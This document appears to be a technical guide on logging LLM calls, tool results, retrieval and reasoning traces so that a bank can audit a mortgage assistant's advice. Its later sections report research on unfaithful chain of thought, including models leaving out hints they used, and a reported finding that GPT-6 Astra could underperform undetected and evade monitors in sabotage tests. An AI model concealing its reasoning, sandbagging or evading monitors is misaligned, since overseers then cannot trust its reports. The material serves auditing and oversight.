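Greptime (2026), a database company, reported in May that the project had announced no date for a stable version, but still called building on the conventions a reasonable bet. That is fair for monitoring, but evidence has to stay readable for years, and the field names have already changed. The project renamed `gen_ai.system` to `gen_ai.provider.name` and removed `gen_ai.prompt` and `gen_ai.completion`. It also asks tools that use version 1.36.0 or earlier to keep doing so unless the company using them chooses the newer names,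 so two tools installed on the same day can label the same fact differently. A bank that searched in December for only the new name would miss any record that used the old one. It should save the version of the conventions with each record and keep a list that matches old names to new ones.

### Where to capture the record

The bank can save these fields in its own application or in a gateway, or it can rely on what the provider saves. A gateway is a server that forwards requests from a company's applications to its model providers. It often also controls spending and switches to another model when one fails.

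| What the bank wants to record | In the application | In a gateway | At the provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template and the values that filled it | Yes | Only if the gateway builds the prompt | No |
| Text that reached the provider | Only if nothing changes it on the way | Yes | Yes, with the provider's own additions |
| Failed attempts and fallbacks | Only its own | Its own, and any that pass through it | Only those sent to this provider |
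| Snapshot, server and settings used | Only what the response reports | Only what the response reports | Yes |
| The customer's identity | Yes | Only if the application passes it on | Only if the bank passes it on |
| Text the customer saw | Yes | No | No |
| Calls from the bank's other applications | No | Yes, if they use the gateway | Yes, if they use this provider |

Only the application has a full record of the customer's side, from her login to the text she sees on her screen. But it may not have the final prompt. TrueFoundry's *Chat Completions* reference shows a request that contains the name of a stored prompt version and a set of variables. If the gateway fills in that prompt, the application never handles the complete text, so it cannot save it. A gateway that switches models can also leave the application with a record of a request to one model and a reply from another.

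A gateway is attractive because one installation can cover every application, including those whose developers never thought about records. It misses calls that a team makes directly to a provider, so the bank would need to block direct calls. It also can't record which parts of a prompt came from the template and which came from the customer database unless the application labels them.

The provider has the best information about what ran. It could record the exact tokens, the snapshot, the server and the settings in effect, though it may not keep or share them. But it has no reason to know which affordability policy applied or whether a filter replaced its reply.

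For the mortgage assistant, the application should keep the main record, and any gateway should save the request and response as they passed through. Both should use the same call identifier, which the bank can also send to the provider. The application should write its part of the record before it sends the request and add the response afterwards, so that the bank still has a partial record if the application crashes in between.

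The bank must also decide in advance what the assistant does when the record store is unavailable. Answering a question about opening hours without a record does little harm, but if a customer asks whether she can afford a loan, it would be better to pass her to a member of staff.

### The record of 3 March

The record below covers the assistant's second model call, which followed the rate lookup and produced the text the customer read.

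Each label beginning with H stands for the hash of a text or file, which the bank keeps in a restricted store under that hash. H1 and H3 are the hashes of the template and the rendered prompt from the earlier example. D1, T1 and R1 point to separate records of the policy passages, the tool result and whatever reasoning text the provider returned.

An engineer can see from this record that the main model answered, not the fallback, and that the customer was not among the one in ten who received the new affordability wording. With only the configuration file, the engineer would have to guess. The bank will have to ask the provider about the entries marked "not sent" and "not returned".

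```
CALL
  call_id:                call-0002
  customer_message:       msg-7719
  previous_call:          call-0001
  sent:                   2026-03-03T14:12:08.910Z
  finished:               2026-03-03T14:12:09.790Z
  record_format:          bank-3

USER AND APPLICATION
  user:                   48213
  conversation:           conv-5520
  application_package:    H10
  deployment:             mortgage-assistant-2026-01-14
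  feature_flags:          new_affordability_wording = off

MODEL
  name_requested:         lender-chat-latest
  name_returned:          lender-chat-2026-02-20
  fallback_used:          no
  provider:               Lender Models (fictional)
  endpoint:               api.lender-models.example
  response_id:            resp-0412
  backend_fingerprint:    not returned

SAMPLING PARAMETERS
  temperature:            0.2
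  top_p:                  not sent
  seed:                   not sent
  max_output_tokens:      not sent
  reasoning_setting:      not sent
  log_probabilities:      not requested

INPUT
  template:               H1 (prompts/mortgage_v12.txt)
  template_values:        H9
  rendered_prompt:        H3
  shortened_by_logger:    no
  tool_definitions:       H6
  policy_passages:        D1
  tool_result:            T1

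OUTPUT
  response_as_received:   H7
  text_displayed:         H8
  display_completed:      yes
  finish_reason:          stop
  input_tokens:           2914 (1800 of them cached)
  output_tokens:          96
  reasoning:              R1
```

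## Recording tool calls, retrieved documents and agent steps

In the record of 3 March, the labels D1 and T1 stand for the policy passages and the interest rate that the model received. The bank has to save the text behind these labels during the call, because by December the rate will have changed and the bank may have rewritten its affordability policy. If the rate on a 25-year fixed mortgage fell from 3.9% in March to 3.4% in December, the monthly repayment on €205,000 would fall from €1,071 to €1,015. An investigator who repeated the lookup in December would judge the March advice against the €1,015 repayment, which the customer was never offered.

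### What to keep for each tool call

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, lists what a tool trace records, including arguments (the values the model gives the tool), outputs, permissions and errors. The bank also needs to record the tool's version, the text that reached the model, and any human approval.

| Field | Rate lookup on 3 March | What the bank can check with it |
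|---|---|---|
| Tool name and version | get_rate, version 3.1 | Which code ran |
| Arguments | 25-year fixed, €205,000 | Whether the model asked about the right product |
| Raw result | H11: rate 3.9%, fee €995, valid until 6 March | What the rate system returned |
| Text passed to the model | H12: "25-year fixed: 3.9%" | What the model could have known |
| Errors and retries | One attempt, no errors | Whether the result came from a repeated or backup lookup |
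| Authority used | Read-only service account | What the tool had permission to see or change |
| Human approval | Not required | Who allowed an action |

Applications often shorten results to save space. Here the application passed on the rate but not the fee. If the customer complained that nobody had mentioned the fee, the bank could compare the raw result with the shortened text and see that the model never received it. If the bank had kept only the raw result, it would wrongly blame the model, and it could not tell from the shortened text alone whether the rate system had supplied the fee.

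If the rate system doesn't respond in time, the application may try again or use a rate saved the day before. The model's input doesn't show which rate was used unless the application labels the result. Retries matter more when a tool changes something. If an agent submits a loan application and the confirmation gets lost, a second attempt may create a duplicate, so each attempt needs its own log entry.

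The authority used is the account and permissions under which the tool ran. In ISACA's example of the assistant that revealed executive pay, this field would have shown that the tool could read data the requester could not. For actions that need approval, the bank should record who approved them, when, and what the approver saw on screen. The screen contents matter because a loan officer who saw only "Submit application?" did not check the figures.

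If the provider runs the tool, as with a built-in web search, the bank can save only what the provider returns. The provider may also call the model several times for one request. Anthropic's *Context editing* page gives an example of a web search response that lists 63,000 input tokens and another 270,000 read from a cache. The 270,000 is a total across several internal calls, and the real context may have been only 63,000 tokens. Token counts in such cases are therefore a poor check on what the model received.

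### What to keep for each search

Before the first model call, the application searched the bank's policy documents. Search software of this kind usually splits documents into passages in advance and stores them in an index. It then scores each passage for similarity to a query, and the application puts the best matches into the prompt. The record of the search might look like this:

```
POLICY SEARCH D1
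  step:                search-01
  query:               "affordability income debts 25-year fixed"
  index_built:         2026-02-27
  document:            affordability policy, version 7 (H13)

  rank  score  passage                        in prompt
  1     0.86   4.2 Repayments and income      yes (H14)
  2     0.81   4.3 Existing debts             yes (H15)
  3     0.74   2.1 Fixed-rate loans           yes (H16)
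  4     0.71   4.5 Overtime and bonus income  no  (H17)
```

The query differs from the customer's message because many applications rewrite the message or have a model write the query. The index date matters because an index can lag behind the documents. If the bank had published version 8 of the policy on 1 March, the search would still have returned version 7 two days later. For a web page, the bank should save the text itself, because the page at that address may have changed by December.

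The application gave the model only the top three passages. An investigator who had the policy document but not the ranking would probably assume that the model had read the rule on overtime. An investigator who had the three passages but not the fourth, which contained the rule, could not tell whether the search had missed it or the application had cut it. The record does not show whether the rule would have changed the advice.

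### Linking the steps into one trace

A trace is the set of records for one piece of work. Each step has its own identifier and a parent identifier, which names the step that started it. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* supplies standard names for agent, tool and retrieval steps. A step can use results from steps that did not start it, so the bank should also list each step's inputs.

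| Step | Started | Parent | Used | Produced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| run-3301, the whole reply | 14:12:08.000 | None | The customer's message | The displayed text |
| search-01, policy search | 14:12:08.040 | run-3301 | The customer's message | D1 |
| call-0001, first model call | 14:12:08.210 | run-3301 | The message and D1 | A request for the rate |
| tool-01, rate lookup | 14:12:08.780 | call-0001 | The request for the rate | T1 |
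| call-0002, second model call | 14:12:08.910 | run-3301 | The message, D1 and T1 | The reply |

Timestamps alone would not show these links. The policy search came before the rate lookup, but the lookup did not use the policy. Timestamps can also give the wrong order. If the rate system's clock ran 0.6 seconds slow, the lookup would appear to start before the model call that requested it.

Wang and colleagues don't count time order as a link between steps, because the order of two steps doesn't show that one depended on the other. They also ask how each link came to exist. Software can record a link as it runs, a person or a model can infer one afterwards, and an agent can declare one, for example by citing a source. The links in the "Used" column are recorded. They show that D1 was in the prompt for call-0002, but not that the reply depended on D1.

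Larger systems divide work among several agents. An underwriting agent might ask a sub-agent to check the customer's payslips. *Slipstream* (2026) notes that sub-agents work in their own context and return shorter results. This one might read 40 pages and return only "income confirmed". The bank has to save the sub-agent's steps too, with the step that delegated the work as their parent, along with the instructions the sub-agent received and the exact text it returned.

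In a handoff, one agent passes the conversation to another and stops. The record should name both agents and include the text passed between them. The receiving system must also keep the original trace identifier. If it creates a new one, the bank will have two separate traces and little except the timestamps to join them.

### When the transcript is not what the model saw

When an agent works for a long time, software shortens its context to fit the model's context window. After that, a full transcript contains text the model can no longer see. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) describes shortening the context through deletion by a fixed rule, summarisation, and compression that a model learns in training. Summarisation is the default in Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, three widely used coding agents.

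*Slipstream* reports that Anthropic recommends starting shortening as early as 5,000 to 20,000 tokens for some kinds of work. The mortgage reply used a prompt of only 2,914 tokens, but an agent that handled a whole loan application could easily exceed that range.

Anthropic's servers can remove old tool results from a prompt before the model receives it. If a company turns this feature on, by default it starts when a prompt exceeds 100,000 tokens. The servers keep the three most recent tool uses and replace each older result with a placeholder. The application has already sent the full history by then, so even an exact copy of its request would contain text that the model did not receive on that call.

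The response includes the number of tool uses the servers cleared, which is eight in Anthropic's example. The servers clear the oldest results first, so a bank that had sent eleven could work out that the first eight were missing, provided it had not exempted any tools and had saved both this field and its own settings. When a reply is streamed, the field comes at the end, so an application that stops reading early will miss it.

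An Anthropic guide for developers describes the cleared material as "old, re-fetchable results". That description fits a file that nobody has edited, but not an interest rate. An agent that fetched the rate again might get a different one, and the trace would then contain two rates.

Anthropic's programming library can also have the model summarise the history, then replace the whole history with the summary. In the documentation's example, this cuts nearly 100,000 tokens to 2,000 or 3,000. The summary comes from a model call and becomes part of the input to later calls, so it needs its own inference record. If the library starts summarising while a tool request is pending, it removes the request, and the model may make it again. An investigator who found two identical requests would need to know that summarising can cause the repetition.

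OpenAI returns an encrypted item instead of a readable summary, which it describes as "opaque and not intended to be human-interpretable". According to guidance in a forum post, *Compact a Response with Previous Response ID*, the user's messages stay word for word, while the item replaces earlier replies, tool calls and tool results. The bank can save the item and everything that went into it, but can't read what the model received afterwards. OpenAI also suggests dropping older material from later requests to make them faster. The bank can do this but should keep the material in its records. Applications can also send only the new message and the previous response's identifier, so a copy of that request would contain almost none of the context.

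It is hard to prevent summaries from losing information. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) explains that the agent writes the summary before it knows the next question, and each later summary starts from the previous one, so it can only discard more. *KVMem* (2026) adds that if two histories produce the same summary, the model can't tell them apart. For example, an agent might look up a rate of 3.9% for one customer and 3.4% for another, and summarize each result as "current rate checked".

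*Beyond Compaction* (2026) warns that summaries can also introduce errors. If a summary changed 3.9% to 3.4%, the transcript would contain the correct rate even though the model had used the wrong one. *You don't need long context* (2026) suggests that an agent could retrieve parts of its history when it needs them, rather than keep everything in context. Each retrieval would then need the same kind of record as the policy search.

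### Storing each message once

The simplest way to record what the application sent is to save the full prompt for every call. In a long run this wastes a lot of space, because each call resends all earlier tool results. *Reducing Cost of LLM Agents with Trajectory Reduction* (2025) reports a total of 1.0 million tokens per software issue for its coding agents.

Suppose that an agent takes 50 steps and each adds 2,000 tokens. The first call sends 2,000 tokens, the second 4,000 and the last 100,000. Together they send:

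`2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 50) = 2,000 × (50 × 51) / 2 = 2,550,000 tokens`

Only 100,000 of these tokens are new text. The bank can save each message once under its hash, as it does with the prompt template, and record each call's prompt as an ordered list of hashes. The messages would take up about 400 kilobytes, and the 50 lists would add 1,275 hashes of 32 bytes each, or about 41 kilobytes. Saving 50 full prompts would take about 10 megabytes.

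The lists also show which messages the application has dropped. If the fourth message is on the list for call 30 but not for call 31, the application stopped sending it at call 31. The lists can't show what the provider removed afterwards, so the bank still needs to save the provider's report of any edits.

In *The Hidden Footprint*, Yu, Gui and colleagues (2026) measured what eight agent frameworks (software libraries for building agents) leave on disk. In one test, an agent read the same 2-kilobyte file 200 times, and one framework, LangGraph, left 323 megabytes. For the three frameworks that saved the full history at every step, doubling the number of rounds multiplied storage by roughly 3.3 to 3.9 (a power-law exponent of 1.74 to 1.95). OpenAI's framework saved each message once, and doubling the rounds multiplied its storage by roughly 1.7 (an exponent of 0.73). The test deliberately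 repeats the same content, so these growth rates may not apply to other work.

The researchers also wrote a program that stores each large block of text once under its hash. On tasks where agents had to answer questions from files, it made the saved data 4.8 to 32.7 times smaller, and all 310 files passed checks after being restored.

In another test, the researchers could rebuild the conversation history of all 194 calls from what six frameworks had saved, but they relied on a separate log to identify where each call began and ended. Only two of the six had saved the system prompt. A bank that depends on a framework's own files should therefore check that they contain the system prompt and a message list for each call.

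When records share a block of text, the bank can delete it only once no remaining record uses it. Matching hashes can also reveal that two customers' records contain the same text. Yu and colleagues recommend keeping a separate store for each client organisation and adding an extra value, called a salt, to sensitive text before hashing it.

### Tracing a claim back to its evidence

A reviewer usually starts with a statement in the answer and looks for what led to it. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends W3C PROV, a general standard for describing how data came about by linking it to the activities that use or produce it and the people or software responsible. PROV-AGENT adds prompts, model calls, responses and tool runs. A developer marks each tool in the code and wraps the connection to the model, and the software then records the links as the agent works.

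The researchers tested PROV-AGENT on a workflow that mimicked a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. For each layer, a physics model predicted the results of different control settings, other software scored them, and an agent using GPT-4o chose which settings to use. Each choice became an input to the next, so one error could affect the rest of the part.

Five example queries showed how an engineer could trace a bad choice back to its prompt and sensor data, or forward to the layers it affected. The live connection between the sensors and the simulation was still under development. The researchers did not measure how complete the records were or how much the recording slowed the system, so the work shows only that such queries are possible. One query is meant to retrieve the "reasoning behind the decision", but its results include the model's own response, which may not accurately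 describe how the model chose.

*LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes a program that works from the transcript of an agent's session. Ordinary software first copies the transcript and divides it into records. A language model then groups the records into steps and phases, and adds links such as "uses", "produces", "checked by" and "supports". A reviewer can start with a claim, follow its links to a file or test result, and open the original record.

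LEDGER was tested on two Codex sessions with GPT-5.5. In one, the agent analysed hourly air-quality data. Its first script failed because an optional software package was missing. LEDGER linked the failure to the repair, the successful rerun, and the tables and plot behind the final report. In the other session, the agent added a route-finding function to NetworkX, a Python library. The first version passed its tests, but the agent later checked how similar functions handled missing points and added a fix with its own test. The trace shows which test covered which part of the code, even though the finished code looks like a single change.

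Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the model's grouping and links can be incomplete, unstable or wrong, so LEDGER keeps the original records visible. The paper's two case studies can't show how often these problems occur, and it does not compare using LEDGER with reading an ordinary log. *TRACER* (2026) links evidence to individual sentences and labels each link as a quotation, a compression or an inference. These links are more precise, but a model also generates them, so a reviewer still has to read the evidence.

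For the mortgage reply, the application can directly record that D1 and T1 were in the prompt. Deciding whether they support the statement that the loan suits the customer takes judgement, and a model could plausibly link that statement to the passage on repayments and income. A reviewer who followed only that link would miss the passage on overtime, because it was not in the prompt. To find it, the reviewer would have to check the search record for what the application left out.

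## What reasoning traces can be captured and what they show

The label R1 in the record of 3 March points to the reasoning text returned with the assistant's second model call. An investigator in December may well open it first, because the customer wants to know why the assistant called the loan suitable, and a reasoning trace looks like a direct answer. R1's contents depend on the provider and on settings that the bank chose, or left at their defaults, before the call.

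### What providers return

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not return the raw reasoning trace from their current models. Depending on the request, the caller gets a reasoning summary, an encrypted copy of the reasoning, both or neither. Anyone who runs gpt-oss, OpenAI's family of open-weight models, can read the raw trace. The table draws on OpenAI's *Reasoning models* and a later copy of that guide, Anthropic's *Thinking*, Google's *Gemini thinking* and OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*.

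| Provider | Documentation as of | Raw trace | Readable summary | Encrypted reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 22 November 2026 (summaries: 4 June 2026) | No | Only if the request sets `summary`; OpenAI may first require the company to verify its identity | By default, if OpenAI does not store the response |
| Anthropic | 25 November 2026 | No | On newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and 5.5, only if the request sets `display` to "summarized"; on Opus 4.6 and earlier, by default when thinking is on | Yes, in the `signature` field |
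| Google | 24 June 2026 | No | Only if the request turns on `thinking_summaries`, and it may still be empty | Yes, in the `signature` field |
| gpt-oss, run by the operator | Undated | Yes | Not needed | Not needed |

Google's older interface has a different switch for summaries, `includeThoughts`.

These terms change from one model to the next. According to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, while the Claude 4 models return a summary. A bank that moved from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7 and kept its settings would stop receiving summaries too, without getting an error. OpenAI has made encrypted reasoning easier to get for callers whose responses it does not store. In June 2026, they had to request it each time, and by November they received it by default.

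A caller who doesn't request encrypted reasoning with the original call may be unable to retrieve it later. In a 2025 forum thread, *Unable to fetch encrypted content with stored responses*, a developer tried to fetch it for a response that OpenAI had stored, and the service rejected the request. Reasoning summaries can be missing even when the caller requests them. A reply in another thread, *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, describes this as known and expected behaviour for OpenAI's o3 model, particularly when a request includes tools. In a third thread, *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27*, a developer reports that one type of summary started coming back empty. These are individual reports, some about old models, but the mortgage assistant uses tools, so the bank should test its own requests before launch.

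An empty R1 could therefore mean that the model did not reason, that the bank did not request a summary, or that the provider failed to supply one. The number of reasoning tokens, which both OpenAI and Google report, helps distinguish these cases (in one OpenAI example, it is 1,024 of 1,186 output tokens). A count of zero means that the model wrote no reasoning, while a positive count with no text means that the bank did not receive what the model wrote. Anthropic sometimes returns "redacted" blocks, in which it has hidden part of the reasoning for safety. Software that collects only ordinary thinking blocks will drop these, leaving an unmarked gap in the record.

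A developer might try to get around these limits by asking the model to include its reasoning in its reply. Several recent Claude models may refuse this request, and Anthropic has a refusal category for it called "reasoning_extraction".

Suppose that the bank's fictional provider returns a summary by default. R1 might then look like this:

```
REASONING R1
  call:               call-0002
  setting_requested:  not sent
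  form_returned:      summary
  text:               "Compared the repayment and the customer's debts
                      with her income. Both are within policy."
  encrypted_block:    H18
  reasoning_tokens:   46 (of 96 output tokens)
```

### Encrypted reasoning and later calls

The bank can save the encrypted block and send it back with a later request. The provider's server decrypts it and puts the original reasoning into the model's context. The bank has no key, so it can't read the reasoning.

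The block is still part of the input to later calls. When an application returns a tool result to a Claude model, Anthropic requires it to send back the thinking blocks that came with the tool request. If the mortgage assistant ran on such a model, the prompt for its second call would include reasoning from the first that nobody at the bank could read. Anthropic's recent models and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models also keep reasoning from all earlier turns by default, whereas earlier OpenAI models used only reasoning from the current turn. The answer at 14:12 could therefore depend on reasoning from 14:05 that the bank cannot read. The `reasoning.context` field in OpenAI's response shows which rule applied, and the bank should save it with the call.

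A saved block can also become unusable over time. OpenAI's models can reuse reasoning only within the same model family. Each Claude model can read blocks from only certain other models, and blocks from some of the newest Claude models work only in the account that produced them or a linked one. Requests to those newest models may also fail if the application has changed the system prompt, the tool definitions or an earlier message. The bank therefore can't be sure that a model it uses in December will be able to read a block saved in March and explain what it contained. Any explanation the model did give would be newly generated text rather than the original reasoning.

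The main reason to keep the block is that the provider might be able to decrypt it if a contract or court required it. The guides describe decryption only as a step in continuing a conversation, so a bank that wants decryption for any other purpose should negotiate it in advance.

### Errors in reasoning summaries

Anthropic's summaries come from a different model than the one the bank called. Anthropic says the summaries preserve the key ideas, but a customer can't check this without the raw trace.

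One of OpenAI's examples shows how loosely a summary can fit an answer. The question is "What is the capital of France?" and the answer is a single sentence naming Paris. The summary mentions adding a hint of the city's charm, though it puts more weight on being direct, and the answer contains no charm. A reader who has only the summary can't tell whether the model considered adding some and decided against it or the summariser embellished trivial reasoning.

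In the mortgage example, suppose the raw trace behind R1 read: "Repayment roughly €1,070 a month, income €3,500, so about 31%, allowed by 4.2. Debts €9,500 but no monthly payments given, assume small." The summary in R1 presents this assumption as a comparison, so an investigator would conclude that the model had checked whether the customer could afford her existing debts, when it had only assumed that the payments were small.

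Several recent Claude models write progress updates between tool calls for people watching the work. If the application has requested reasoning summaries, these updates arrive in the same kind of block as the reasoning, and the two look identical. An investigator might then mistake a status message for a reason for the decision.

### Hint experiments

The raw trace may also be an unreliable account of how the model reached its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) defines faithfulness as how closely the steps in a trace match the reasoning the model actually used. Researchers can't easily observe that reasoning, so in one common test they add something to the prompt that changes the answer and then check whether the trace mentions it.

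Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known test of this kind in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). As Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me*, they gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 multiple-choice questions from two standard tests and added hints, such as an expert's supposed opinion or an answer key hidden in the question's data. When a hint influenced the answer, Claude's trace mentioned using it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. Traces that left this out tended to be longer than those that included it. Training the models to get more answers right raised the disclosure rate a little before it levelled off. When training led a model to exploit hints for reward, its trace mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

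Those figures describe models from early 2025. Young repeated the experiment on 12 newer and older reasoning models, most of them open-weight, including several released in late 2025 and early 2026. It had four steps:

1. Ask each model 498 questions without a hint.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, for example that a Stanford professor believes the answer is B.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer.
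4. Check whether the trace acknowledges the hint.

The result for each model is a simple proportion:

`faithfulness rate = switches whose trace acknowledges the hint / all switches`

Across 41,832 runs, five types of written hint led models to switch answers 10,276 times. The traces acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. Rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size made little difference. QwQ-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think both have 32 billion parameters, but their rates were 56.3% and 81.0%.

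Young measured acknowledgement in two ways. The main method used a language model (Claude Sonnet 4) to judge whether the trace depended on the hint. The other used software to search for telltale words such as "professor", counted any match as acknowledgement, and sent the remaining traces to a panel of three language models.

| The hint | Switches | Acknowledged, according to the single judge | Acknowledged, searching for keywords first |
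|---|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| An expert believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| A stolen answer key gives this answer | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The second row matters most for anyone reading a trace after a complaint. The keyword method counted nearly all the traces as acknowledging the expert, but the judge counted only about half of them as relying on the expert's opinion. A trace can mention a factor and then give other reasons for the answer, and careful readers may disagree about what that means.

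Most of the difference between the two studies could come from their methods rather than from newer models being more transparent than those of 2025. DeepSeek-R1 was in both experiments, and its acknowledgement rate rose from 39% to 74.8%. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that his judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement, and that the service he used may have updated the model.

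Chance may also have lowered some of the rates. Young asked each question once with each hint, at a temperature of zero, which does not guarantee the same answer twice. If 9% of answers would have changed between identical runs, and a third of those changes were to the hinted option, about 179 switches per type of hint would have occurred without any influence from the hint. That is more than a quarter of the 650 switches in the first row. If none of those traces acknowledged the hint, excluding them would raise the rate from 35.5% to about 49%. The effect would be small for the stolen answer key, which produced five times as many switches.

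Using keywords alone, Young also found a mention of the hint in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of the replies that a user would see. For GPT-OSS-120B, the larger gpt-oss model, the figures were 93.0% and zero. A company that saved only that model's replies would have found no sign of the hints, so raw traces are worth saving even though they are incomplete.

Outside researchers can't run the same test on the latest Claude, GPT or Gemini models, because the providers no longer return the text the test examines. A test on summaries would measure the model and the summariser together. If a model acknowledged a hint 70% of the time and the summariser kept 80% of those acknowledgements, only 56% of the summaries would contain one.

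### Why a trace can be evidence without being an explanation

A reasoning trace is part of the model's output and isn't guaranteed to match the computation that produced the answer. The wording of a question could lead a model to the answer "suitable" before it writes a plausible case for it.

Several experiments support this objection. Young describes work by Lanham and colleagues, who cut Claude models' traces short or inserted mistakes and checked whether the answers changed. If a model gives the same answer without half of its reasoning, it did not need that half. The answers depended on the trace much more for some tasks than for others.

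The problem also occurs without artificial hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* used ordinary questions and looked for contradictions. For example, a model might say yes when asked whether river A is longer than river B, then yes again when asked whether B is longer than A, with a plausible argument each time. At least one of those arguments can't be the real basis for its answer. The study found that reasoning models contradict themselves this way less than other models but are still not entirely faithful.

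Omissions may also follow a pattern. In another study that Young cites, Cornish and Rogers gave 445 logic puzzles to DeepSeek-R1. The model acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. On these results, an investigator would be wrong to trust a model to mention everything else just because it reliably flags suspicious information.

A trace can be useful even if it is incomplete. According to Young, Baker and colleagues distinguish the strict requirement that a trace mirror the model's internal computation from the weaker one that it correlate with behaviour people care about. Researchers call the second property monitorability, meaning how well someone can detect what a model is doing by reading its reasoning. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* describes a 2025 paper in which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and his co-authors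 argued that chain of thought was valuable for monitoring but "fragile".

A reasoning trace is most likely to show how a model reached its answer when the task is too hard to do without writing steps down. In a standard language model, the calculation for each token passes through a fixed number of layers. If a task needs a longer chain of steps than those layers allow, the model has to write intermediate results and read them back. For example, an underwriting agent might add up a year of payslips while leaving out irregular overtime. If a subtotal in its raw trace is €300 too high and the final total is too high by the same amount, the agent almost certainly used the subtotal.

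The mortgage reply was a much easier task. The model wrote 46 reasoning tokens and could probably have called the loan suitable without them, so this trace deserves less weight than the underwriting agent's, even if it reads just as well.

### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI reported that its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, was harder to monitor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says Astra is better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information in it. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model's system card as finding a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with previous models, and lower monitorability than Sol for most output lengths.

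According to the system card quoted in *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, OpenAI tested Astra both without altering the signals its monitors received and with an incentive for the model to evade monitoring. When given that incentive, Astra could deliberately underperform in tests without detection, and it sometimes evaded the monitors during sabotage tasks.

OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides reasoning inside innocent-looking text. It infers that the risk of evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. This fits the argument about hard tasks, but it also suggests that traces from short exchanges like the mortgage reply may be less reliable.

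The results are limited evidence about ordinary advice. OpenAI says that its findings on evasion come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring, whereas nobody told the mortgage assistant to hide anything. OpenAI also says that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than Sol overall. The tests check for signs of misbehaviour, but the bank wants to know whether the trace includes the facts that led to the advice, and a model could do well on one and badly on the other.

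Future models may need to write even less. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes Astra's use of looped Transformers, a design that passes a calculation through the same layers several times. The model does more calculation for each token, so it needs fewer written steps. The safety experts Fortune interviewed worried less about Astra's reasoning than about other companies extending the technique until people could no longer read a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting non-profit, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability.

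By 22 November OpenAI was recommending a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, for most reasoning work, and the September results do not cover it. An investigator should look for results on the exact snapshot in the record before deciding how much to rely on its trace.

### What an investigator can conclude from a trace

A raw trace is good evidence that the model wrote about a fact while producing the answer, but weak evidence that the fact determined the answer. A factor missing from the trace may still have influenced the answer.

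Suppose that the customer database had added "pre-approved: yes" to the prompt on 3 March, and that the raw trace did not mention it. The investigator can estimate how much this silence is worth:

`P(influence | no mention) = p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + (1 − p)s)`

Here p is the probability, before reading the trace, that the note influenced the answer. The disclosure rate, d, is how often the trace mentions a note that did have an influence, and s is how often it does not mention a note that had none. If p is 30%, d is 60% and s is 100%, a trace that does not mention the note lowers the probability from 30% to about 15%. In practice a model may mention a note and then set it aside, which lowers s. If s is 50%, the probability falls only to about 26%. The 60% figure for d is close to the rate Young found with the keyword method for answer keys in metadata, but that result comes from exam questions,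 so it does not measure the bank's own assistant.

The table applies the same reasoning to other claims the bank might want to make about the reply.

| Claim | What a raw trace can support | What a summary can support | Better evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model considered her debts | Yes, if the trace discusses them | Probably, though the summariser may have changed the meaning | The raw trace |
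| The model called the loan suitable because the repayment was 31% of her income | Only that it wrote this down as a reason | Less than the raw trace | Tests that change her income |
| The "pre-approved" note played no part | No | No | Tests that remove the note |
| The model never received the rule on overtime | No | No | The rendered prompt |

This also affects what the bank writes to the customer. R1 supports the statement "The model's reasoning summary refers to your income and debts," but not "The assistant recommended the loan because your debts were affordable," which would be wrong in this example.

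Traces are most useful when they point to something the investigator can check elsewhere. If the bank had received the raw trace, its engineers would have seen the words "no monthly payments given, assume small" and looked at the template, which supplies the customer's total debts but not her monthly payments on them. They could have confirmed from the rendered prompt that the payments were missing, without relying on the trace.

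## Choosing how much intermediate reasoning to log

The bank had to decide before 3 March how much reasoning text to save. Saving all of it could mean storing personal data, secrets and half-formed ideas that the reply leaves out.

However much reasoning the bank logs, it should keep the rendered prompt, the tool results and the reply. With a closed model, the policies below apply only to reasoning summaries and encrypted blocks, and the bank can't check the blocks for personal data.

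### Five logging policies

The table shows what each policy would let the bank answer in December about its calls in March.

| Policy | What the bank could still answer | What it could not answer |
|---|---|---|
| Keep nothing | What the model received and wrote and, from the token count, how long it reasoned | Whether the reasoning mentioned her debts |
| Keep the summary | Which subjects the reasoning covered, as the summariser described them | Whether the model checked a figure or assumed it |
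| Keep traces only for consequential or flagged calls | What the model wrote about each fact in those calls | Whether it wrote the same in other calls |
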